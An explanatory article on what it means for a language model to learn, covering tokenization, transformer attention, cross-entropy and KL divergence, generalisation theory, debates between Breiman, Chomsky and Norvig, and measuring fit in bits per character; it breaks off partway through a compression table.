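# What it means for a language model to learn: fitting parameters to text, and whether the result matches the world or the people who wrote it

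## What a language model is and what it could be said to approximate

A language model is a mathematical function that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a passage, it returns a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, and a program can use those probabilities to score a sentence or to write one. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers fit those numbers to a very large body of text by running the model over it and changing the numbers until the model's predictions match the text as closely as they can get them to. A language model is therefore an approximation, like a curve drawn through measurements. People disagree about whether it approximates only the text, the world that the text describes, or the way the people who wrote the text choose their words.

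### From a straight line to a next-token distribution

A simple example of fitting is choosing a line $y = ax + b$ to match three measurements, (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 6). The slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ are the line's parameters, and once they have values, the line gives a prediction for every $x$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the line predicts 2, 3 and 4, which miss the measurements by 1, 2 and 2. The error, calculated as the sum of the squared misses, is 9. Raising the slope to 2 changes the predictions to 3, 5 and 7 and reduces the error to 1. Further small adjustments lead to $a = 1.5$ and $b \approx 1.67$, where the error is about 0.17 and any change to either parameter increases it. The final line passes through none of the three points, which is a failure if the goal is to reproduce the measurements, but not if we treat them as noisy readings of a straight-line relation.

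A language model is fitted in the same way, with a different function in place of the line. The input is a text, called the context, and the output is a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to each token that could follow, with the probabilities adding up to one. The error measure is a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that came next. The adjustment moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

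A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, a popular way to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the training text, adds the merged pair as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the engineers chose. Once *He* is in the vocabulary, *Hello* is split into four tokens, *He*, *l*, *l* and *o*, instead of five. Frequent words tend to end up as one token and rare names as several. Each token also has a number, which only marks its place in the vocabulary. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*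 (2025), *Hello*, *world* and *!* become 7592, 2088 and 999.

### One context through a transformer

The function that maps the context to the distribution is nearly always a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. For example, the context *Rovers beat United by three goals to* has seven tokens if each word is one token.

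The first step is the embedding. The model holds a table with one row of numbers, a vector, for each token in the vocabulary, and it fetches the seven rows it needs. These numbers are parameters like any others, and with 50,000 tokens and 1,000 numbers per row, the table alone contains 50 million of them. In the simplest design, the model then adds to each vector a second one that depends only on the token's position. Without this step, *Rovers beat United* and *United beat Rovers* would supply the same set of vectors.

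Attention is the step in which information passes between positions. The model multiplies each vector by three matrices of parameters and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every position. It takes the dot product of the query at *to* with the key at each position up to and including *to*, scales the results, and converts them into weights that add up to one. The output at *to* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all positions together, in the notation of *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023),

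$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. If training has produced parameters that put large weights on *beat* and *three*, the vector at *to* now carries something about who won and how many goals the winner scored. That is the information a predictor needs in order to make *four* improbable. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, side by side and combines their results.

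No position uses information from the positions after it. The practical reason, according to Buchanan and colleagues, is that the model can then make a prediction at every position in a single pass over a document, so a document of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand training examples. After attention, a small network processes each vector separately, using the same parameters at every position, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a steady range. Attention and this small network make up one layer, and modern transformers stack dozens of layers, each with its own parameters.

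The last step turns the final vector at *to* into probabilities. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) calls it unembedding: a multiplication by one more matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function makes the scores into a distribution,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2 for *one*, 1 for *nil* and 0 for *two*. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because an exponential is never zero, every token in a real vocabulary gets a probability above zero, even an unlikely one such as *banana*.

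*All or None* (2024) cites a proof that models of this general form can approximate any conditional distribution to any precision if their vectors are long enough. The proof covers real-valued inputs, and the paper suggests only that similar results may hold for next-token predictors. Even a proof for next-token predictors would show that good parameter values exist, but not that training finds them.

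### From the next token to a whole text

Next-token probabilities are enough to give a probability to an entire text. The chain rule of probability multiplies them:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives *Rovers* a probability of 0.001 as the start of a text, *beat* 0.05 after *Rovers*, *United* 0.02 after *Rovers beat*, and a special end-of-text token 0.1 after *Rovers beat United*. Multiplying these gives the complete text a probability of one in ten million. Probabilities this small are normal because there are so many possible texts. The multiplication is exact, since any distribution over texts factors this way, so all the error in a language model lies in the individual conditional probabilities.

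The end marker is there so that the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes a toy language whose texts consist of the letter *a* repeated $n$ times, with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. A next-token rule that gives probability ½ to another *a* and ½ to stopping produces this distribution, and ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … sums to one. A predictor that gave stopping too little probability could leave some of the total on texts that never end. Wagner and Abend mention this exception in *Express Your Doubts* (2025), a position paper on reading probabilities off language models, and add that common language models meet the known criteria for avoiding it.

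### Training, prompting, sampling

Training changes the model's parameters, while prompting changes only the context. If a user writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and then begins "Paris is the capital of", the first sentence will raise the probability of *France*, but the function the model computes stays the same. Sampling happens outside that function. A program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the context, and runs the model again.

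A model's output depends on both the model and the rule for picking each token, so anyone who judges the model by its output is judging the rule too. Wagner and Abend note that random draws from a perfect model would produce text with the same distribution as its source, while always taking the most probable token removes all the variety. If a source reports heads for 60% of coin tosses, random draws would produce heads 60% of the time, and always taking the most probable token would produce heads every time.

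What a model could be said to approximate also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Most people who use a chatbot meet a post-trained model, which is a base model trained further on chosen examples, human preferences or rewards for completing tasks. Training on examples uses the same kind of loss, but developers choose the answers to be helpful, so the source is no longer text at large. Rewards are a bigger change, because they score individual outputs. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer, and developers add a penalty to stop the model from moving too far from the base model.

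Wagner and Abend conclude that the two kinds of training call for different probabilities even when the words are the same. After *The keys to the cabinet*, an ideal base model should give *are* a probability roughly equal to how often it follows those words in written English. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the right answer is *are*, and an ideal answerer should give it a probability near one. Their argument concerns ideal models, and a real post-trained model, constrained by the penalty, probably falls somewhere between the two. Still, the argument implies that a probability taken from a chatbot is weak evidence about how well pretraining fitted the text.

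### Where the method came from

The idea is much older than the transformer. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) recounts that in 1913 Andrey Markov counted how often one token followed another in a long text. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used such statistics to generate text. For his closest imitation of English, he picked a word from a book opened at random, turned to another page, read until he found the same word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the process with the new word. The result includes "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought quite reasonable, although each word depended only on the one before. He stopped there because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work. Later count-based models, called n-gram models, used computers to do the counting. They calculate the probability of a word after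 two others by dividing the number of times the three occur in sequence by the number of times the two do. In the football sentence, such a model can use only the words *goals to*, and for longer contexts there is soon too little data. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, calculated that a full table for ten-word sequences with a vocabulary of 100,000 words would have $10^{50}-1$ free parameters. They instead gave each word a short vector of learned numbers and trained a neural network to predict the next word from the vectors. Training on one sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom then also raises the probability of a dog running in a room. Recurrent networks, which process a text token by token, also came into use. In 2017 the transformer dropped recurrence and relied on attention to connect positions in the text.

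### The text, the world and the people

Suppose Rovers won the match 3–2, but a news agency first reported 3–1 by mistake. Most newspapers copied the error, and a few printed the right score. The table gives invented figures for how the sentence *Rovers beat United by three goals to* might end.

| Next word | Share of the printed reports | What happened | Share of people who, not having followed the match, guess this word |
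|---|---|---|---|
| nil | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| one | 0.85 | 0 | 0.45 |
| two | 0.15 | 1 | 0.20 |

A model that gives *one* a probability of 0.85 approximates the text very well but is wrong about the football match. Putting all the probability on *two* would be right about the match, but further training on these newspapers would push the model towards the error. Neither model comes close to people's guesses in the last column, which depend on what football scores are usually like. A model could reproduce those guesses using only a table of common scores, without any part that works as a person does when finishing a sentence. A model can therefore resemble people in the words it produces or in how it arrives at them, and evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other.

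The training procedure specifies text as what the model is to approximate. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) describes pretraining as building an approximation of the data distribution. That distribution is partly a fiction, because most long contexts occur only once in the training text, and the single token that follows does not show what the probabilities ought to have been. Theorists therefore treat the training text as a sample from an idealised source, the training distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) assumes that each document is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but acknowledges that real collections contain duplicates and that the real world changes. A model can also fit the sample without fitting the source, by storing passages.

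Whether a model that fits the text well also matches the world depends on how people report the world. Wagner and Abend argue that next-word probabilities match the probabilities of events only if the text consists of faithful reports of what its writers observed, and that text in general does not. They cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) is more optimistic, treating language as the product of a whole society making sense of its shared experience, so that a model of the text implicitly models the output of that process. In the football case, if newspapers usually get scores right, a predictor that kept track of matches would do well on newspapers, but so might one that kept track of agency reports, and the fit alone does not distinguish them.

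No single writer is a base model's target. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) represents each text as the work of a speaker with particular beliefs, such as the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók or a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker, and the model's target as an average over all such speakers. *Text analysis and deep learning* (2021) points out that what a writer knew and intended is not visible in the text. A model can pick it up only as far as it leaves traces in the words. The 0.85 matches neither a reporter who was at the ground, who would write *two* with near certainty, nor an editor working from the agency's first report, who would write *one* just as confidently.

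## Choosing a loss and fitting the parameters

A model trained on the football reports moves towards a probability of 0.85 for *one* because of the loss its engineers chose. The error for the straight line was a sum of squared misses. For language models, engineers nearly always use maximum likelihood, which means they look for the parameter values that make the training text most probable.

### From likelihood to KL divergence

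Suppose the context *the cat sat on the* occurs ten times in a training text, and the next word is *mat* six times, *sofa* three times and *moon* once. A model with only these three words in its vocabulary gives all ten outcomes a joint probability of $p_{\text{mat}}^6\,p_{\text{sofa}}^3\,p_{\text{moon}}$. If each word has a probability of one third, the joint probability is about one in 59,000. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 raise it to about one in 7,900, the highest possible value. For a single context, then, the maximum-likelihood probabilities are the observed shares.

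For a whole corpus the product is far too small for a computer to store, so training programs work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, and dividing by the number of tokens $N$ gives the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

None of these operations changes which parameter values are best, so maximising the likelihood and minimising the cross-entropy select the same values. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and a token given a probability of one eighth has a loss of three bits.

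The loss splits into a part that training can change and a part that it cannot. Let $s_i$ be the source's probability for word $i$ in some context and $p_i$ the model's. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i s_i\log s_i$ gives

$$-\sum_i s_i\log p_i=\underbrace{-\sum_i s_i\log s_i}_{\text{entropy of the source}}+\underbrace{\sum_i s_i\log\frac{s_i}{p_i}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The entropy does not depend on $p_i$. It is the lowest possible loss, since even a perfect predictor could not foresee all of the text, and researchers can only estimate it for real text. The KL divergence is the additional loss due to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, prove the same identity for distributions over whole strings, so parameters that minimise the loss also minimise the KL divergence from source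 to model.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Each log ratio in the sum is weighted by the source's probability, so a word that does occur, but that the model had nearly ruled out, adds a lot to the total. A model that gives *moon* 0.0001 and divides the rest between *mat* and *sofa* two to one has a KL divergence of 0.86 bits, against 0.29 for a model that gives each word a third. In the reverse direction, where the model's probabilities are the weights, the first model has the lower divergence, at 0.15 bits against 0.35.

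The opposite mistake adds little to the loss. If a model has the right proportions but puts 5% of its probability on words that never follow, its loss rises by only 0.07 bits, though one in twenty of its samples in this context would be nonsense. A low loss is therefore better evidence that a model allows for what people write than that it excludes what they would not. Engineers have a practical reason to accept this, since they can estimate the loss from samples of text alone, while the reversed divergence would require the source's probabilities, which nobody has.

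### One context, one step at a time

The usual way to find the adjustments that lower the loss is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each adjustable number. In the cat example the adjustable numbers are the three scores that go into the softmax. Using natural logarithms and writing $y_i$ for the scores, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\sum_j e^{y_j}-\sum_i s_i y_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}=p_i-s_i.$$

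The gradient for each word's score is the word's predicted share minus its observed share. When the three scores are equal, the gradient is −0.27 for *mat*, 0.03 for *sofa* and 0.23 for *moon*. A step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the scores, which raises the score of *mat* by 0.27 and lowers the other two.

| | *mat* | *sofa* | *moon* | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.585 |
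| After one step | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.43 |
| After two steps | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.37 |
| Observed shares | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |

The steps shrink as the predictions approach the shares, and the loss approaches its floor of 1.30 bits without reaching it. A step that is too large can overshoot. A first step of size 10 would give *mat* a probability of 0.95 and raise the loss above its starting value, to 2.10 bits.

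Real training differs mostly in scale. The program takes a small random batch of text and computes the same difference at every position, where the observed share is one for the token that came next and zero for every other token. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to those differences, and changes all the parameters slightly. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" refers to the random choice of each batch.

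### What changes when contexts share parameters

If every context had its own row of scores, the procedure would produce a table of counts, with all the trouble that n-gram models have. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) quantify the trouble in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*: in a text of $T$ tokens with a vocabulary of $W$, a given sequence of $r$ tokens appears $T/W^r$ times on average. With a million tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and sequences of two tokens, that is 0.0004 times.

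A transformer has an unembedding matrix instead of such rows. The matrix holds one output vector per word, which every context shares, and a word's score is the dot product of its output vector with the context's vector. Suppose the context vectors for *the cat sat on the* and *the dog lay on the* both have length one and point in similar directions, with a dot product of 0.8. One training step on the cat sentences, changing only the output vectors, moves the scores in the dog context 0.8 times as far as those in the cat context. If the three words each started with a probability of one third in the dog context, they now have probabilities of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, although the model has not been trained on any sentence about the dog. The step would not change the scores in a context whose vector is at right angles to the cat context's vector.

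Sharing can also do harm. If the second context had been *the rocket landed on the*, where the text always has *moon*, the same step would have raised its loss from 1.585 to 1.87 bits. Later batches with rocket sentences would counteract this change. Since the context vectors also depend on parameters, training can also move the vectors for the cat and rocket contexts apart until they stop interfering. Much of what a language model learns is probably which contexts to treat alike, and in what respects.

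Kong and colleagues make this precise for a simplified kind of text. In their model, a score has two components. One comes from a function common to all documents, which makes *nice* or *bad* likely after *Yesterday, the weather was* and *cat* unlikely. The other depends on a hidden context drawn separately for each document. In a story set in a bar, for example, *beer* is more likely than *three-course menu* after *ordered a*. Learning the common function requires pooling many documents, while the hidden context has to be inferred from the one document it belongs to. Kong and colleagues prove a bound on a transformer's error that depends on the network's design, the vocabulary, and the number and length of the documents. Their proof assumes that no score is very large or very small, which is false of real text because most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. They present the model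 as a starting point for theory, not as a description of English.

### The source is partly a choice

The derivation treats the source as given. In practice, laboratories filter the text they collect, remove duplicates, and weight some kinds of text more heavily, and each choice changes the shares the model is trained to match. If a laboratory wanted more writing about space and counted the page with *moon* three times, the observed shares would become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the floor would rise from 1.30 to 1.50 bits. A model could then have a higher loss than another model and still match its own source more closely, so losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text.

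Deduplication can even change whether the text agrees with the world. Suppose the football figures came from twenty newspapers, seventeen of which reprinted the agency's report with the wrong score, while three sent their own reporters. Removing the copies leaves one wrong report and three right ones, so the share of *one* falls from 0.85 to 0.25, although the match, the model and the loss are the same. Here the engineers' decision to count a copied text only once favours the truth. In another case it might remove the evidence that most people agree on something. So to understand the claim that a model approximates "human text", we need to know which text, and in what proportions.

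The source is known exactly only for artificial languages. Schulz and colleagues generated strings from small probabilistic grammars and trained small transformers on them, so they could measure the KL divergence directly. They proved that it is a sum of divergences for the grammar's parts, each averaged over the contexts in which that part can begin. Their models improved on all the parts in parallel. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* had found learning in stages, but it used grammars without recursion and models that predicted only the last token. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, models that did well overall still failed on deeply nested strings. These strings are rare under the grammar, and the loss weights each mistake by how often the source produces a context where it can occur. A model can therefore come very close to the lowest possible loss without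 mastering the rule that generated the text.

### Why a fitted model can be right about new text

Matching the training text is useful only if the match carries over to text outside the training set. Universal approximation theorems, such as the proof about transformers that *All or None* cites, cannot show that it will, because they establish only that good parameter values exist, not how a network fitted to a finite sample behaves between the sample's points.

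Statistical learning theory used to explain when low error on the training data implies low error on new data. Its central notion is capacity, roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is small compared with the sample size, with high probability every function in the class has nearly the same error on new data as on the training data. The theory gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit any data, because it would contain a good fit whatever the truth was.

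Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that image classifiers generalise well without meeting this condition. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a random one. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters learned the random labels perfectly and was right on 9.78% of the test pictures, about as good as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same procedure, the network also reached 100% on the training set, but it was right on 85.75% of the test pictures. Networks even fitted pictures made of pure noise, and on ImageNet, which has a million pictures in a thousand categories, a network learned random labels with 95.2% accuracy.

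Only the labels had changed, so the network's size, architecture and training algorithm cannot by themselves explain the difference between 9.78% and 85.75%. Zhang and colleagues also tested regularisers, which are meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Switching on two of them raised the test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they helped but were not the reason the network generalised. Zhang and colleagues then proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of what the Inception network had.

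When many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, the inductive bias determines which one is chosen. Part of this bias comes from gradient descent. If we use it to fit two numbers to the single requirement $a+b=2$, starting from zero, the possible solutions include (2, 0) and (5, −3). But the two components of the gradient are always equal, so both numbers rise together and stop at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Nothing in the requirement favors small numbers, so this preference comes from the way gradient descent searches. Zhang and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent finds the same kind of solution for linear models in general.

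Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that such preferences, which he calls soft inductive biases, explain most of what puzzled people about the random labels. His running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. It can bend to fit almost anything, but it will use a straight line if the data lie on one. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, for every data set and sample size he tried. He argues that an old theorem covers the case. If someone assigns each possible function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most one, then with probability $1-\delta$

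$$R\le\hat R+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(\delta\,P(h)\big)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the expected error of $h$ on new data, $\hat R$ its error on $n$ independent training examples, and $\Delta$ the range of possible errors. Giving more weight to functions with shorter descriptions makes $-\ln P(h)$ roughly proportional to the size of the compressed model file. With a billion examples and a model that compresses to 100 million bits, the added term is about $0.19\Delta$. At 10 billion bits it is about $1.9\Delta$, which guarantees nothing.

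The theorem does distinguish the two cases in the random-label experiment. A network that has learned 50,000 random labels from ten categories must store them, which takes at least 166,000 bits. That alone makes the added term 1.07, so the bound allows an error rate above 100%. A network that has found a pattern in the true labels may compress much further. Wilson cites adapted versions of the theorem that still give informative bounds for language models, where the tokens in a document are not independent and the loss has no upper limit.

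In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) accept such bounds as mathematics but deny that they close the explanatory gap. In the classical theory, low capacity is a property of a whole class of functions, and the theorem linking it to small generalisation error doesn't assume that the world is simple. The newer accounts call an individual function simple because it is smooth, has small parameters or has a short description. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Counting parameters is also unreliable, since the class of curves $\sin \alpha x$ has one parameter and infinite capacity. The compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the data.

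That seems right, and Wilson's practical point still holds. After training, anyone can check whether a model is compressible enough for the bound to be informative. The bound does not explain why photographs or sentences allow compressible fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss two possible answers without endorsing either. The world itself may be simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim, or the simplicity may come from how people collect and organise data. The second idea looks promising for text, since people write in conventional forms so that others can follow them, but it is so far more a suggestion than a result.

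A preference for simple functions is not always an advantage either. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adapted networks' activation functions, the small nonlinear steps between layers, to particular data sets and found tasks for which the usual bias towards simplicity was not the best one. A known example is shortcut learning, in which a network tends to settle on an easy cue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. A model that tracked agency reports instead of football matches would have taken such a shortcut.

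### How overfitting and leaked test text show themselves

The ten cat sentences can also illustrate overfitting. Suppose they come from ten different documents whose earlier pages give no clue to the last word. A large model can tell the documents apart and learn the ending of each, giving it a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two words 0.01. Its training loss is then 0.03 bits, far below the floor. On a new document, it has to reuse an ending from one of the ten, which is right 46% of the time given the three words' shares. Its loss on new text is 3.6 bits, more than twice that of a model that gives each word a probability of one third.

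Training loss alone would rank this model first, so researchers also measure the loss on held-out text as training proceeds. If both losses fall, the model is learning something that carries over to new text. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss starts to rise, the model has begun to overfit. Model size doesn't reliably predict when this happens. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a pattern called double descent, in which test error falls as models grow, rises near the size just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

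The check fails if held-out text has leaked into the training text, which is called contamination. If nine in ten held-out documents were copies of training documents, the model that stored endings would have a held-out loss of 0.39 bits. In this toy case the leak is easy to detect, because no predictor can average less than 1.30 bits on new text. With natural text the lowest achievable loss is uncertain, so a suspiciously good score is harder to recognise. Signs of contamination include a much lower loss on passages with copies on the web than on comparable passages without them, and a score that drops when someone rewords the test questions without changing their meaning.

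Splitting the data by date is a cleaner protection. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes a 1970s attempt to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles, which used five years of measurements for fitting and the following two for testing. The false-alarm rate in the test was too high, and the project failed. A linguistic example uses the sentence *colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in the 1950s as a grammatical sentence that no one had ever uttered. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it gave the sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the same words in reverse. But newspapers could have printed the famous sentence by then, so Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, repeated the test with a cruder model and books published between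 1800 and 1954, and still found a ratio of about 10,000.

### Is a good fit knowledge?

A clean held-out test can establish that a model predicts well, but people have long disagreed about whether predicting well amounts to knowing anything about the process that produced the data. The statistician Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, 98% of the field by his estimate, assume a form for that process, such as a straight line plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on test data. Breiman favoured the algorithmic approach. He argued that conclusions drawn from an assumed model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and may be wrong if the model predicts poorly. He preferred to get the predictions right first and try to understand them afterwards. On a letter-recognition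 task, a forest of decision trees had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single tree, which is easier to interpret.

Breiman's own evidence also shows that good prediction alone cannot establish that a model has the mechanism right, because many different models can predict about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty for a linear equation, and often many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the best but imply that different variables are important. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell incompatible stories about the same facts.

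The statistician David Cox raised a different objection in a comment printed with Breiman's article. He granted that a black box may be the better choice when the future resembles the data, as in short-term economic forecasting. But people often want to predict what would happen under changed conditions, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used X-rays 10% less. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Language models have this problem when they fail on inputs outside the training distribution.

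Chomsky raised a more fundamental objection at a 2011 MIT symposium. Answering a question from Steven Pinker, he said that researchers working on statistical models of language had adopted a notion of success unknown in the history of science, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". *Straw men and Bee Science*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the remark to a lecture he gave the previous year, in which he contrasted this work with physics. He thinks a table of word probabilities, however accurate, doesn't explain why sentences have the structure they do. Speakers also don't choose their third word by looking up the previous two.

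Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, answered that science has always needed accurate description as well as insight. He separated Chomsky's general complaint from the technical arguments, which he thought were mostly about one obsolete kind of model. Chomsky had written in 1969 that the probability of a sentence is a useless notion, because any new sentence would have to get a probability of zero. Smoothing methods avoid this problem by reserving some probability for what has not yet occurred, and the softmax avoids it too. Chomsky had also observed that a model that remembers only a fixed number of words cannot choose between *fiddle* and *fiddles* after *I never, ever, ever, …* once there are enough *evers*. Norvig agreed, but the argument applies only to word chains. A model with attention can use *I* directly, as long as it is still within the context.

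Chomsky also argued that no child could learn a billion parameters in the hundred million seconds of childhood. This assumes that the child learns them one at a time. In the cat example, a single step changed all three scores, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would change all 50,000 scores.

These replies do not refute Chomsky's complaint about insight. Norvig concedes that a model with billions of parameters is hard to make sense of, and claims only that engineering success is evidence, not proof, that a model has got something right scientifically. One of his examples supports both sides. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes can be given by the formula $n(n-1)/2$ or by a table covering zero to nine justices. The two agree over that range, so Norvig concludes that they are the same theory and that any preference between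 them must rest on other grounds. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, while the table would have no entry. Both would still score perfectly on a held-out test limited to courts of nine or fewer.

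## Measuring the fit in bits

Two models' losses per token on a held-out test are often not directly comparable. The models may split the text into tokens of different lengths, and their developers may have used logarithms with different bases or given the models different amounts of context. Converting the losses to bits per character corrects for the differences in tokens and logarithms, but the models must still be tested with the same amount of context.

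### From loss to bits per character

To calculate bits per character, an evaluator runs the model over held-out text, adds up the losses of all $N$ tokens in bits, and divides by the number of characters $C$:

$$\text{bits per character}=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

If a paper gives only the average loss per token, converting it to bits per character takes two divisions. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token for English text, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Dividing by $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ gives 3.69 bits per token. Dividing again by the paper's estimate of roughly three to four characters per token gives between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character. That range is wide enough to hide most differences between good models, so an evaluator who has the text should count its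 characters instead of relying on a typical ratio.

Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, gives a perplexity of $e^{2.56} \approx 2^{3.69} \approx 12.9$. A model that gave equal probability to 13 tokens at every step, always including the correct one, would have about the same loss. Perplexity is easy to picture, but it still depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 13 with tokens of four characters, and another has a perplexity of 8 with tokens of three. The first model's loss is 3.7 bits per token, or 0.93 bits per character. The second's is 3 bits per token, or 1.0 bits per character, so the first model fits the text better despite its higher perplexity.

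In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used bits per character to compare 31 public models from different developers. They collected web pages, computer code and mathematics papers from the most recent months available, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them. They gave every model the same 1,900-token context, because a longer context makes the next token easier to predict. They scored the text with a sliding window, because cutting it into separate pieces would leave the first tokens of each piece with almost no context. The main comparison included only base models.

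### The loss as the length of a file

Bits are the natural unit because the loss is also the length of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding connects the two by turning any predictor into a compressor. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the last words of two cat sentences, *mat* and *sofa*, and both sender and receiver have a model that gives *mat*, *sofa* and *moon* probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so *mat* gets the part from 0 to 0.6. The sender then divides that part in the same proportions, so *sofa* gets the piece from 0.36 to 0.54. Any number in this piece identifies the two words. The binary numbers that begin 0.011 run from 0.375 to 0.5, entirely inside the piece, so the sender transmits 011. The receiver makes the same divisions and recovers *mat*, then *sofa*.

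The width of the final piece is the product of the probabilities, 0.18, and $-\log_2 0.18$ is 2.47 bits. The sender needed three because a message must consist of whole bits. This rounding happens once per message, not once per word, and adds at most two bits. For the endings of all ten cat sentences, the total loss is 12.96 bits, and arithmetic coding needs at most 14. If the sender's model gave each word a probability of one third, the total loss would be 15.85 bits. The difference of 2.9 bits is ten times the KL divergence of 0.29 bits, so the divergence is the number of bits per word that a sender wastes by using the wrong model.

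Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* described a similar arrangement with people in 1951. A person guesses a passage letter by letter, and someone writes down a dash for each correct guess and the correct letter for each wrong one. An identical twin who would make the same guesses could restore the passage from the dashes and letters. Two copies of a language model come much closer to making identical guesses than two people do. The receiver recovers the text exactly, so this is lossless compression, unlike the blurred copy of the web to which language models are popularly compared.

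Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried the method with Chinchilla, an older model with up to 70 billion parameters, and with small transformers that they trained on Wikipedia. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the model's size to that of the compressed text.

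| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
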